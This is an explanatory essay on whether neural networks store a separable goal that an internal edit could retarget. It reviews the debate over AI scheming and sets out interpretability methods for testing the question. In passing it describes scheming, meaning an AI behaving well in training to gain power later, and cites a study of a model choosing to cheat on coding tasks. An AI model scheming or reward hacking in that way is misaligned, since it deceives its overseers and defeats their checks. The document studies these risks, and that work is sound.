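# Testing whether a neural network stores its goal separately: added vectors, activation patching, representation swaps and weight edits

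## What a goal slot is and why people disagree about it

A goal slot is a hypothetical part of a neural network whose content determines what the network pursues. An engineer could change that content without changing the network's skills or beliefs. AI safety researchers disagree about whether trained networks contain one. The disagreement matters for the debate about scheming, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training in order to gain power later, for ends its developers never intended. Some arguments for expecting scheming assume that a network's goal is separate from the intelligence that serves it, so that training could replace the goal and the same intelligence would then serve the new one. Those arguments lose a premise if networks don't separate the two.

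Take a small agent that walks through a grid of rooms. A lamp at the entrance shines red or blue, a red ball and a blue ball lie somewhere in the rooms, and training has rewarded the agent for reaching the ball that matches the lamp. A network could do this by storing the colour in one place and having a single walking routine that depends on what is there. Overwrite "red" with "blue" in that place and the agent should walk to the blue ball, round whatever walls stand in between, as well as it ever walked to the red one. Changing what a system pursues by an internal edit, with its competence kept, goes by the name of retargeting. But a network could also earn the reward with two large stocks of habits, one that a red lamp triggers and one that a blue lamp triggers: turn left at this sort of doorway, follow that sort of wall. An agent made of habits might look just the same from outside, and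 it would have no single place to overwrite. (A colour that arrives with each new task is a modest sort of goal. The scheming arguments concern ends that a system carries from one task to the next, but the structural question is the same.)

### Carlsmith's slot and engine

The vocabulary comes from Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on how likely ordinary training methods are to produce schemers. Carlsmith observed that some writers on scheming talk as if a model had a "goal-achieving engine" cleanly separable from its "goal slot". The engine consists of the model's picture of the world, its ability to work out means to ends, and its other capabilities. On this view, if the content of the slot changes, the engine smoothly pursues the new goal without having to change itself. Carlsmith was describing an assumption in other people's arguments. He allowed that future models might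 have this structure, but doubted that humans do.

The assumption matters to one account of how scheming arises. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes a network in tiny steps, each in a direction that improves its current score. Suppose an AI in training to do science has become curious only about the task at hand, and this curiosity lowers its reward somewhat. One change that would raise the reward is to extend the curiosity to the far future, because an AI with long-range ambitions has a motive to please its trainers for now. If the time horizon sits in a slot, a small change there might be enough, and the reward would rise at once. Otherwise training has to change habits, tastes and patterns of attention together, and it is hard to see why each tiny step would raise the reward. Carlsmith gives the example of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the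 near term, and whom no sufficiently small adjustment of his synapses seems likely to make devoted to the distant future. He puts limited weight on this argument because intuitions about what small steps can reach in a space of so many dimensions are unreliable, and people have felt just as sure that eyes could not evolve.

Carlsmith calls goal-directedness "clean" when a system's cognition separates into a goal and an engine. He calls it "messy" when it emerges from a tangle of locally triggered heuristics, impulses and desires, with no firm lines between final goals, subgoals, capabilities and beliefs. He regards this as a spectrum and admits that he is not fully clear about it. His example is two equally intelligent and fit applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob is a soft-hearted animal advocate who wants the wages to give to animal charities, while Fred is indifferent to animals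 and loves the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because horror and disgust will slow Bob down however hard he tries. Bob's compassion is part of both his values and the way he perceives and acts. If a network's values and skills overlap like this, replacing the values will disturb the skills, and the definition of a goal slot will fit only approximately.

### The case against goal realism

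Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, replying to Carlsmith's report, see little reason to expect a slot. They named the opposing view goal realism, which holds that a system's goals are real internal causes, prior to its behaviour. They named their own view goal reductionism. It holds that talk of goals only summarises patterns of behaviour, which are produced by many context-triggered habits.

Belrose and Pope came to the question of goal slots through the counting argument for scheming. According to that argument, far more of the possible goals would lead a system to scheme than would not, so training will probably produce a goal that does. This treats the possible goals as about equally likely, and they reject such reasoning in general. But the philosopher Michael Huemer has defended a restricted version, in which one spreads probability evenly over the things that explain and never over the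 things they explain. If goals explain behaviour, this version might justify counting them. The attack on goal realism rules out that defence, but someone who already rejects the counting argument doesn't need to decide whether networks have goal slots.

Their argument about computation draws on Beren Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023). A fully factored agent has a world model that predicts consequences, a reward function that ranks them and a planner that picks the best plan, and an engineer can swap any of these without changing the others. But planning afresh at every step takes a huge amount of computation, so practical systems often learn a policy, a direct mapping from situations to actions, which in effect stores the results of planning for one reward function. The policy is fast, but it may be very bad for any other reward. The system's knowledge of the world can also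 shrink, because training does nothing to preserve information its task doesn't need. In the grid of rooms, an agent whose lamp had only ever shone red would not need to store a colour and might not record where blue balls are.

Belrose and Pope conclude that future AIs will probably lack the architecture that makes goal realism plausible. Millidge's conclusion is more moderate. He places full separation at one end of a trade-off curve and thinks that humans and powerful deep learning systems both sit somewhere along it, partly modular. Their position on the curve must depend on the tasks they perform. Storing a target separately adds overhead, and an agent gets something in return if it faces a new target every time, but not if it has one lifelong task. The overhead is therefore a reason to doubt that a network has a perfectly clean goal slot, but a rather weaker reason to doubt that a system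 trained on thousands of different tasks has a partial one.

Belrose and Pope also argue that an inner objective, even where one exists, need not govern what a system does. A hospital planning system might have a language model generate N plans for an operation, use a classifier to estimate each plan's odds of leading to a malpractice suit, and pick the plan with the lowest estimate. This system contains an explicit objective, but "minimise lawsuits" is a poor description of what it pursues, because the language model's tendencies determine which plans come up and the classifier only influences the choice among them. As N becomes enormous, the winning plans will be those that happen to fool the classifier, such as having staff clean an operating room for ever and never operate. Belrose and Pope see no reason for the winner to be a plot to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling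 surgery, since nothing in the classifier's training would give such a plan an extreme score.

This example fits oddly in an argument against slots, because the hospital system is highly modular. An engineer could replace the lawsuit classifier with one that estimates cost, and the language model would go on proposing plans as before. The example does show that a replaceable objective may have little influence over behaviour, but it relies on a crude form of search, a single round of random sampling. Belrose and Pope anticipate this objection. They argue that any real inner optimiser would still use an internal classifier's scores to select among internal computations, so the gap between inner objective and outward behaviour would remain. That is less clear for a system that builds its plans step by step towards the objective than for one that chooses among plans another component produced.

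They also have a philosophical reason for putting behaviour first. An agent's goal cannot change without a change in what the agent would do in some possible situation, and they argue that this kind of dependence usually indicates that behaviour is more basic. The argument is unconvincing, because a gas cannot change its temperature without changing what some thermometer would read, and nobody concludes that thermometer readings are more basic than temperature. Carlsmith responded with an everyday example. He buys a flight to New York because he wants to go there, and he has a representation of that aim and of how the flight serves it. An explanation of the purchase that left out the representation would seem to leave out the cause.

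### Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search

The most explicit case for something like a slot predates this exchange. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) proposed that researchers with good enough tools for reading a network could align it directly. They would find the network's internal concept for whatever they want it to pursue, find its internal search process, and make that concept the target of the search. This would solve the inner alignment problem, which is how to get a system to pursue the objective its trainers chose, but the trainers would still have to choose a good objective. The proposal assumes that the network's concepts are close enough to human ones for people to find them, and that the network contains a search process that can take different targets.

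Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, defended the assumption about search. He defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in a problem or goal from a broad range and returns a plan for it. He expects training to produce one mainly because it would be compact. The fewer parameters a policy needs, the more parameters can vary without breaking it, so compact policies fill more of the space of possible networks and training is more likely to find one. A network that meets many kinds of problems needs generality, and a few general pieces need fewer parameters than many specialized ones. Planning is also recursive. Finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle involves finding a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different destination, so a search that accepts any destination can call itself to solve it.

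Efficient search needs shortcuts, and Wentworth thinks these depend mostly on the environment rather than on the goal. For example, someone planning a path through a maze can ignore the walls, which makes the shortest path a straight line, and then prefer corridors that reduce the straight-line distance to the target. This rule sometimes fails, but it is as useful for finding a red ball as a blue one.

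Commenters challenged his argument. One pointed out that if the chess engine Stockfish were asked to keep as many pawns as possible instead of winning, its specialised judgement of positions and its endgame tables would become useless. Another doubted that a system with a limited computing budget could search very much. It might compare ten plans or a million, but most of the work would be in generating those plans, as with the hospital planner. Ivan Vendrov disputed the compactness argument. If trained networks had so many spare parameters, he argued, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 ten- or a hundredfold, but in practice performance drops sharply after roughly a factor of two. Lucius Bushnaq answered that a factor of two is already a good deal of slack, and that the spare directions need not line up with individual parameters that could be deleted. Vendrov still moved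 substantially towards expecting search-like algorithms, because general methods for generating shortcuts exist.

Wentworth's later reply to Belrose and Pope narrows the disagreement. He rejected their inference that end-to-end training leaves a network without modules, since evolution also shaped organisms end to end and produced very modular ones. But he thought their overall picture was probably mostly true of language models, though false of humans. He also doubted, with low confidence, that general-purpose search is the compact solution in the architectures of the time, and he expected most of the danger to come from different architectures.

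### Positions in between

Human behavior doesn't fit neatly with either side's view. Wentworth mentions a man whose job over a couple of years included building a prototype of an office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Carlsmith agrees that people must have some engine for instrumental reasoning that they can turn to new purposes, but he points out that you may not want a cookie until you walk past the jar, and may then grab one without deciding to. One commenter asked Wentworth whether anyone with complete power to read and edit an adult's brain could retarget that person's search, and expected that nobody could. Wentworth expected that it could be done, but that the result would pursue its one target much more single-mindedly than a normal person would.

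The same exchange raised a difficulty with finding a goal slot. A recursive search has a target at every level, and most of these targets are temporary, but Wentworth wants to change only the outermost one. For example, an agent on its way to the red ball may first be aiming for a doorway. An edit that replaces the doorway with another target will change the agent's next few steps but not its final destination.

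A network may also have several goals whose influence varies with the situation. *Scheming AIs* considers mixed models, such as one that pursues both reward on the current task and gold things for their own sake. Carlsmith finds such mixtures fairly plausible where goal-directedness is messy. A network might also compute a new objective for each situation. It would then have something like a goal slot, but the contents would last only as long as the situation.

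It is also unclear what a slot would contain. *On Goal-Models* treats a goal as a model of how one wants the world to be, comparable to a model of how the world is, rather than as the usual function that scores every outcome. An architect's ideal of a cathedral, for example, includes how each part fits the others. A goal that detailed could occupy far more of a network than the colour of a ball would, and a single small edit would be unlikely to replace it.

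### The parts of a network that an edit can change

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute what they compute, supplies the terms for testing any of this. A network has weights, numbers that training fixes and that stay the same from one input to the next, and activations, numbers that it computes for one particular input. Computation passes through a series of layers, each of which uses its weights to turn the activations it receives into new ones. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how this works in a transformer, the design behind modern language models. The input arrives as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output:

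h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the output of the layer's attention module, which brings in information from other positions, and m(ℓ) is the output of its multilayer perceptron, which transforms the information at one position. Each layer adds these outputs to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the initial encoding of the input plus the outputs of the layers so far. A change an experimenter makes at one layer therefore passes on to the layers after it.

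A vector h of d activations is a point in d-dimensional space, and many researchers suppose that a concept such as "blue" corresponds to a direction φ in that space. If so, the dot product of φ and h roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ to h strengthens it. Barez and colleagues judge that this holds for some concepts but fails for others, which may need a subspace (a small set of directions taken together) or a curved structure. They also caution against reading too much into a success. For example, researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

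All four kinds of edit can be illustrated in the grid of rooms with the lamp shining red. An experimenter can add a steering vector to the agent's activations as it walks. This vector is a fixed direction, such as the average difference between activations under a blue lamp and under a red one. In activation patching, the experimenter records activations during a run with a blue lamp (the donor run) and pastes them over the activations at the same place in the red-lamp run (the recipient run). A representation swap replaces only the part of the activation that encodes the target, changing red to blue but keeping the recipient run's encoding of the walls and the agent's position. A weight edit changes the network's stored numbers, so that a red lamp sends the agent to the blue ball on every later run too. If the agent then finds its way to the blue ball from anywhere in the grid, that is evidence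 for a separable target, but an agent that moves erratically may still have a goal in a form or place that the edit missed.

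## Stating the claim so that an edit can count for or against it

The claim that a network's goal is separable predicts nothing until someone says what a successful edit would change and what it would leave alone. A simple formula helps. Write the agent's action at step t as

a(t) = F(g, b(t))

where g is the goal, b(t) is everything the agent takes to be true at that moment (its own position, the walls, where each ball lies), and F is the machinery that turns the two into an action. Beliefs change with each observation, while the goal stays fixed for the length of a task. If the goal is separable, some edit replaces g with another goal g′ and leaves F and b(t) as they were.

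### Four demands on an edit

After such an edit the agent should pursue g′. It should also keep its skill, because F is the same. In the grid of rooms, for example, an agent retargeted from red to blue should reach the blue ball by routes about as short as those it takes when the lamp really shines blue.

The edit should also leave the network's beliefs unchanged. An experimenter can check this with a probe, a small classifier that reads a fact off the activations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a language model navigating grid worlds and recovered a rough map showing the positions of the agent and the goal. A tester could read out a map like this before and after an edit. Only the entry for the goal should differ, and if the walls have moved, the edit has changed more than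 the goal. Arghal and colleagues also compared the agent's actions with both its own map and the true one. Comparing them with its own map matters because an agent with a wrong map may walk away from the object it is trying to reach.

The remaining requirement is downstream use, which means that later computation uses the edited value as it would use one the network had produced itself. Since g enters the formula at every step, the new goal should keep guiding the agent's actions as its beliefs change. If a door closes on the way to the blue ball, the edited agent should take another route. An edit that merely biased the agent towards left turns might get it to the blue ball in one layout but would fail once the door closed. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) reports a test of this kind on a language model trained to track a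 state through a series of moves. Changing the next move after the edit changed the model's answer to match.

An agent can meet these demands for red and blue without having a general goal slot. Suppose it has two sets of habits, one for each lamp colour, and a stored colour that selects between them. Overwriting the stored colour would redirect the agent perfectly, because each set already contains everything needed to pursue its colour. But this agent's slot accepts only two entries, and the argument about scheming needs a slot in which training can write a long-term goal that was never one of the entries.

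### Goals that combine

A stricter standard comes from cognitive science. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that goals are compositional, meaning that they combine with other goals and with new knowledge about the world, and that behaviour changes systematically as a result. Someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury will still go on practice runs, but will lengthen them gradually. If they then learn that stretching prevents injuries, they will start stretching too.

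Abel and Ho use the example of a rat to show how combining goals differs from combining behaviours. One goal is to reach a big cheese and a small blue one, and the other is to reach the big cheese and a small pink one. If the rat averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small pieces, whereas it collects all three if it combines the goals before planning.

The same test can be run in the grid of rooms by writing red and blue into the supposed slot together. An agent that plans from the slot's contents should fetch one ball and then the other, while an agent with two sets of habits will more likely waver between two routes. A similar test uses a green ball that the agent has often walked past but that no lamp has ever signaled it to fetch.

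A failure on new combinations counts against the slot only if the ordinary input can do better. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, studied OpenVLA, a network that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. In 5 of 24 runs on new combinations of goals, the robot instead carried out a similar task from its training, such as putting the bowl on the stove when the instruction named the cream cheese. An internal edit shouldn't be expected to produce a combination that the instruction itself can't. Abel and Ho also don't make compositionality a necessary condition for having a goal. An edit that works for trained targets but fails for new combinations is therefore evidence of a narrow slot, which is still more than we would expect if goal reductionism were true.

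### Changing the goal or changing a belief about it

The most common mistake in reading these experiments is to confuse a changed belief about where the goal object is with a changed goal. To tell goals from habits, psychologists use devaluation, in which they make an outcome no longer rewarding and see whether the animal stops working for it. Abel and Ho mention this method, but their example is moving the water in a maze to a new place. In the formula, this changes b but not g, since the rat wants water as much as before. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, distinguish the two changes. They count an action as goal-directed only if it responds both to changes in what it brings about and to changes in the value of that outcome.

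An edit can redirect an agent without changing its goal. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes an agent that explores four connected rooms in search of a goal location. Researchers set its representation of every place in one room to the negative of its representation of the goal, and the agent then systematically avoided that room. The edit left the goal unchanged and altered only how the agent represented the room. Similarly, the 11 cheese-tracking channels in the network that Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) may hold a belief about where the cheese is rather than a goal.

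To separate the two in the grid of rooms, put the red ball in the east room and the blue ball in the west room, with the lamp shining red. Find an edit that sends the agent west. Now apply exactly the same edit, without recomputing it, in a second layout that differs only in having the blue ball in the north room. The possible explanations of the original success predict different things:

| What the edit changed | Blue ball in the west room | Blue ball in the north room |
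|---|---|---|
| The goal, from red to blue | Agent goes west | Agent goes north |
| The belief about where the red ball lies, from east to west | Agent goes west | Agent goes west |

If the agent goes east in the second layout, the edit has failed there, which suggests that the edit depended on some detail of the first layout.

A network that goes west both times may still have a goal slot. At some point it may combine the goal with the map to get "the target is in the west", a value that depends on both g and b. An edit to that value will work only until the ball moves. In that case, the tester has edited too late in the computation and should try again closer to where the lamp's colour enters.

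The pair of layouts does not test whether the edit made the agent mistake the blue ball for a red one, since an agent with that belief will also follow the blue ball north. Testing for this mistake requires a situation in which colour matters for some other reason. Suppose the agent has learned that a certain door opens only for someone carrying a red ball. An agent that mistakes blue for red will carry the blue ball to the door and expect it to open, whereas an agent whose goal has changed will still know that the blue ball won't open it. In general, an agent uses the same beliefs whatever its goal, so a changed belief should show up in tasks unrelated to the edited goal.

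### Why a failed edit is weak evidence

An edit that meets none of the demands doesn't show that the network has no goal slot, because the edit may have been in the wrong place. For example, OpenVLA's ten tasks share one scene, so the instruction alone determines which one the robot should do. When Srivastava and Aqlan added a fixed vector at the instruction's tokens at layer 8, the robot switched to the other task in 12 of 18 runs. At layers 12 to 20, they tried several fixed vectors and also patched in activations once before the robot began choosing its actions, but the robot didn't switch in any of those 158 runs. Testing only the later layers would have led to the conclusion that the goal couldn't be replaced.

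The later edits probably failed because the goal was still available elsewhere. By layer 16 the last token of the prompt largely determined the first component of the robot's action, but the network could still draw on the unedited instruction when computing the remaining components. Such redundancy may be common. Mini and colleagues describe the goals of their maze-solving network as redundant, distributed and retargetable. If a network has five copies of its goal, editing one may not change its behavior, but editing all five could retarget it completely.

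Small samples make failures look more decisive than they are. Most individual edits to OpenVLA had only 18 runs, and 0 successes in 18 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 18%.

The edit may also never have taken effect. Research on habits has had the same problem. Balleine and Dezfouli warn that an animal that fails the tests for goal-directed action may only be confused or forgetful. In several experiments on people, researchers fed participants a snack until they were full, then counted those who kept pressing a key to earn it as acting from habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. When they ran a similar experiment in which the devalued outcome meant losing money, habit-like behaviour was much rarer. The remaining cases were associated with devaluation that had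 worked poorly, and the researchers found the same pattern when they reanalysed data from two of the earlier studies. Averages had hidden this because the snack had become less appealing to participants on average.

The equivalent check on a network is to train a probe for the target and record its output after the edit, at several layers in each run. If the probe decodes blue at the edited layer but red five layers later, something has restored the old goal. If it decodes blue throughout and the agent still walks to the red ball, the probe has found a representation of the target that doesn't control the agent.

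### Search that is tuned to the old goal

A different reason for failure came up in the discussion of Wentworth's proposal to retarget a network's search. One critic pointed to A*, a standard algorithm for finding routes, which examines places in order of the score

f(n) = c(n) + h(n)

where c(n) is the number of steps it takes to reach place n and h(n) is an estimate, or heuristic, of the number of steps from there to the goal. To retarget A* an engineer has to change h as well as the goal. The critic expected the heuristics of powerful systems to be highly specific to their goals, and saw no clear way to replace them.

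An outdated h can make the search much longer even in a simple case. Suppose the red ball is ten rooms east of the agent and the blue ball is ten rooms west, in an open grid where the agent can step in four directions. An edit makes blue the goal, but h still measures the distance to red. The room with the blue ball then scores 10 + 20 = 30, and the search must first examine the 371 rooms with lower scores. If h measured the distance to blue, the search would examine only the ten rooms along the way, including the one it starts in. An agent that can examine only 100 rooms per decision would never find the blue ball, although the edit had changed its goal.

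Shortcuts that serve any target, such as Wentworth's example of ignoring the walls, solve the problem only if the heuristic and the test for having arrived read the target from the same place, so that one edit changes both. A tester can look for a mismatch between the two by varying the difficulty. If the edited agent reaches a blue ball two rooms away but not one ten rooms away, and does better with more computation, the likely cause is a heuristic still aimed at the old target. This agent fails the requirement that the edit preserve its skill, so strictly speaking its goal isn't separable. But unlike an agent made entirely of habits, it has a search process that accepts a new target, and some further training might repair the heuristic.

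### A retargeting score

Whether an agent reached the blue ball is easy to record, but the raw rate can mislead. An unedited agent will sometimes blunder into the blue ball, and even an agent with a blue lamp will sometimes fail to reach it. A retargeting score corrects for both:

retargeting score = (edited rate − baseline rate) / (ceiling rate − baseline rate)

The baseline is how often the unedited agent reaches the new target. The ceiling is how often it does so when the experimenter changes the input, here by making the lamp shine blue. Suppose each condition has 200 runs. The edited agent reaches the blue ball in 120 of them, the unedited agent in 10, and the unedited agent with a blue lamp in 180. The score is (0.60 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 0.65, so the edit had roughly two thirds of the effect of changing the lamp. If the runs are independent, a 95% confidence interval for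 the score is about 0.56 to 0.73.

Researchers who patch activations already use scores of this form. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) divides the change that a patch produces in the output by the difference between a clean run and a corrupted one. A retargeting score can also be calculated for OpenVLA. In ordinary runs, the robot completed its assigned task 78% of the time and stalled in the rest, so it never completed a different task. With a baseline of zero and a ceiling of 78%, 12 successes in 18 runs give a score of about 0.86. This is approximate, because the ceiling comes from all ten tasks and 18 runs are few.

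The score doesn't show how the unsuccessful runs failed. In the invented example, the edited agent missed the blue ball 80 times. If it went to the red ball in 70 of those runs, the edit often didn't redirect the agent, and the agent's skill may be intact. If it wandered about in 70 of them, the edit damaged the agent. These very different results get the same score, so a report should count the two kinds of failure separately.

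The tester must also choose what to measure. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend including at least one continuous measure, such as the log-probability of an output, because a yes-or-no outcome can hide a partial effect. But a continuous measure of a single step can make an edit look more effective than it is. One patch to OpenVLA at layer 16 moved the first component of the robot's action 95% of the way towards the new task and the other five components by at most 4%, but it redirected none of 18 runs. Partial effects can help a tester find the right place in the network, but a claim about goals has to be tested on whole runs.

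Testers can also inflate a score by watching results come in and stopping when they look good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides confidence intervals that remain valid under this kind of monitoring. To use them, the tester must state which situations and edits the average covers, which is worth doing in any case.

The ceiling is harder to establish when training has given a system a lasting goal, because experimenters have no input like the lamp to switch. The best substitute may be a second network trained from the same starting point to pursue the other goal, but its skills could differ for unrelated reasons, which would make the score less informative.

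### Controls

Any large disturbance might knock an agent off its path to the red ball and sometimes land it at the blue one. The usual control is to add a random direction of the same length as the real edit. This control is necessary, but an edit can easily outperform it without being specific to its task. Shih and colleagues steered the language model Qwen towards putting verbs into the past tense, and measured each edit against a much more extensive patch. The vector built for the task had 0.54 of the patch's effect and a random direction had 0.18, but three other directions of the same length, including one built for a different task, had between 0.61 and 0.67. Comparing the vector only with the random direction would have made it look specific. In Llama, on a translation task, the task's own vector scored 0.82 and no alternative exceeded 0.09. A tester in the grid of rooms should therefore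 also try a vector built from some irrelevant contrast, such as open doors against closed ones.

Another control is an edit that should change nothing. The experimenter replaces the activations from one run under a red lamp with those from another run under a red lamp. If the agent then reaches the red ball less often, the procedure itself impairs the agent and accounts for part of any shortfall in the real experiment.

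The edit should also be tested on layouts other than those used to compute it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), researchers replaced the instruction to each of four robot policies with meaningless filler, then restored the original task by editing a single layer. They computed each edit from runs in the same scene under the true instruction, and note that it restores a goal the policy already executes. The result shows that an edit can supply a missing goal, but not whether it would work in a new scene or override an instruction for a different task.

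New layouts should be no harder than the old ones, or a loss of skill may look like a failure to retarget. Arghal and colleagues made new layouts by reflecting, rotating or transposing each grid, or by swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the unedited agent's performance, so a drop after an edit would be due to the edit.

### Calibration on networks with a known structure

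Before relying on a method's results for an unfamiliar network, a tester should try it on networks where the right answer is known. A goal-conditioned policy, which receives its goal as a separate input, is the obvious example of a network with a slot. Its goal is certainly separate at the input, though training may mix it with other information further in, as in the later layers of OpenVLA. Researchers have more control if they build the structure themselves. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to do this: compiling a simple program directly into a network's weights, and training a network so that its internal steps match those of a chosen program. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) used the second to make *InterpBench*, a collection of transformers with known circuits for testing interpretability methods.

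The agent with two sets of habits and a selector needs its own calibration network, and something close to one exists. *Gradient Routing* (2024) trained a gridworld policy to reach two kinds of square, called diamond and ghost. It confined what the policy learned about each kind to a separate module and trained a gating network to choose between the modules. Editing the gate should redirect this policy from one kind of square to the other, but not to a third kind. A method that can't distinguish this network from a true goal-conditioned policy isn't testing for a general goal slot.

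The network without a slot is harder to design. An agent that has only ever seen red lamps is unsuitable, because changing the lamp has no effect on it and the score has no ceiling. The agent needs to handle both colours without storing the colour in any one place. One could compile a long table of rules, each of which depends separately on the lamp's colour. Any single edit should then change a few actions at most, and a method that gets a high retargeting score has probably done more than replace a goal.

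This check is especially important for methods that search for the right representation by training. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied methods that learn a mapping between a network's activations and the variables of a hypothetical algorithm, then swap the values of those variables. With a flexible enough mapping, the swaps had the predicted effect 100% of the time even in language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They also proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm. Restricting the mapping to linear functions avoids this but misses anything the network encodes nonlinearly.

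Calibration can also show that a method cannot detect absence. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured how strongly various directions in a language model overlapped with a subspace for moral content. At one token position, directions already known to be moral scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below 0.56, the top of the range for random directions. A low score at that position therefore couldn't show that a direction was unrelated to morality. Likewise, if a method's edits do no better than random ones on a network with a known goal slot, their failure on a second network is no evidence that the second network lacks a goal slot.

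## Adding a vector to the activations

Adding a steering vector is the cheapest of the four edits, because it takes hardly any training and no account of how the network works. To retarget the agent in the grid of rooms, an experimenter records the activations h at one layer in runs with a blue lamp and in runs with a red lamp, and takes the difference between the two averages:

v = mean(h, blue lamp) − mean(h, red lamp)

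In a new run with a red lamp, the experimenter adds a multiple of this vector and lets the later layers continue from the result:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the edit. The vector can also come from a linear probe, which scores an activation for "blue" by taking its dot product with a list of weights w. Adding w to h raises that score. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) points out that many of the best-known methods for steering language models use this formula when they run and differ mainly in how they obtain v.

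### Contrast, layer, positions and strength

Anything that differs on average between the two sets of runs ends up in v. If the blue-lamp runs take place in larger rooms, v will partly encode room size. Running each layout under both lamps avoids this, but real tasks don't always allow such pairs. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, looked for a direction that represents cheating on coding tasks. They compared passages in which a model decided to cheat with the rest of the same transcripts, and did the same for passages in which it declined to cheat. The two directions overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.35. Both kinds of passage tend to come shortly before the model acts, so the first direction alone would partly have encoded being about to act. Subtracting one direction from the other removed the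 shared part.

The usual way to choose a layer is to try several and keep the one where steering works best. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this rule for persona vectors, which are steering vectors for personality traits, built automatically from a written description of the trait. The rule suits changing behaviour, but it is risky for testing whether the goal is stored separately, because it may favour a layer where a large added vector easily changes the output over the layer where the network stores its goal.

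The experimenter must also decide where in the input to add the vector, and for how long. Some methods edit a single token, while others add the same vector at every token, which amounts to changing a bias in the network. An agent that sees the lamp at every step may need the edit at every step, because otherwise it will read "red" again. If the agent sees the lamp only once and has to remember it, one edit should be enough, and needing to repeat it would suggest that the agent isn't storing the new value.

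Researchers usually choose the strength, α, by trial and error on runs set aside for tuning. A small α has no effect, and a large one produces activations unlike any that occurred in training.

### A worked case

Suppose the layer has just three activations. The first is high when the target is red, the second is high when it is blue, and the third counts nearby walls. The experimenter runs two layouts under both lamps:

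| Layout | Red lamp | Blue lamp | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0, 2) | (0, 3, 2) | (−3, 3, 0) |
| B | (5, 0, 4) | (0, 5, 4) | (−5, 5, 0) |

The difference between the averages is v = (−4, 4, 0). The wall count cancels because both averages use the same layouts. With α = 1, the red-lamp activations become (−1, 4, 2) in layout A and (1, 4, 4) in layout B. These are close to what a blue lamp produces, but the red value is still 1 in layout B, and in layout A it is −1, which neither lamp would cause.

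Much more of the old target remains if the vector comes from a different contrast. Suppose the experimenter compares a blue lamp with no lamp, and the first two activations are zero when the lamp is off. Then v = (0, 4, 0), and adding it in layout B gives (5, 4, 4), where red is still the stronger target. Doubling α gives (5, 8, 4). The agent may now walk to the blue ball, but only because the blue activation is larger than the red one, which is still 5. Vectors for traits and tasks often come from this kind of contrast, between inputs that show an attribute and inputs that don't.

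Even the better vector shifts the activations by the same amount in every run, whatever they held before, instead of setting them to a particular value. If it is added in layout A when the lamp is already blue, the result is (−4, 7, 2), whereas an edit that replaced the target would leave the activations unchanged. An easy test is to apply the edit to runs that already have the new target and see whether the agent gets worse. There may also be copies of "red" at other layers and positions, which the addition doesn't change. So when adding a vector sends the agent to the blue ball, this is evidence that the direction influences which ball the agent fetches, but not that blue replaced red.

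### Comparing the edit with natural changes

A tester can judge whether an edit is abnormally large by comparing it with the change that the lamp itself makes. If dᵢ is the change in activations when the lamp in layout i goes from red to blue, the ratio is

ρ = |αv| / median |dᵢ|

where the bars stand for length. In the worked case the changes have lengths of about 4.2 and 7.1, and v has a length of about 5.7, so ρ is 1 when α is 1. Averaging can only shorten vectors, so a difference of means from matched pairs is never longer than the average natural change unless α is above 1. A probe's weights have no such built-in scale, since their length depends on how the probe was trained. For them α = 1 has no special meaning, and the comparison has to be made explicitly.

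The natural scale of an added vector can vary a good deal between tokens, so it is best worked out at each position rather than as a single ratio. Heyman and Vandeputte compared a language model's activations on the same response with and without an instruction to be sycophantic. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. A constant vector of average size is therefore too weak where the instruction has a large effect and too strong elsewhere. They trained a small function to set the strength at each token from the activations there, and their method beat existing steering methods on three benchmarks.

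### The lexical-task experiment

Shih and colleagues tested whether effective steering recreates the state a model reaches by itself, using a past-tense task on Qwen and a translation task on Llama. Each prompt gave ten worked examples followed by a query. In the correct version, the examples paired every word with its right answer, such as "dog" with "perro". The shuffled version mismatched the same words and answers, so it no longer demonstrated the task. With each edit, the researchers tried to make the model do the task despite the shuffled examples.

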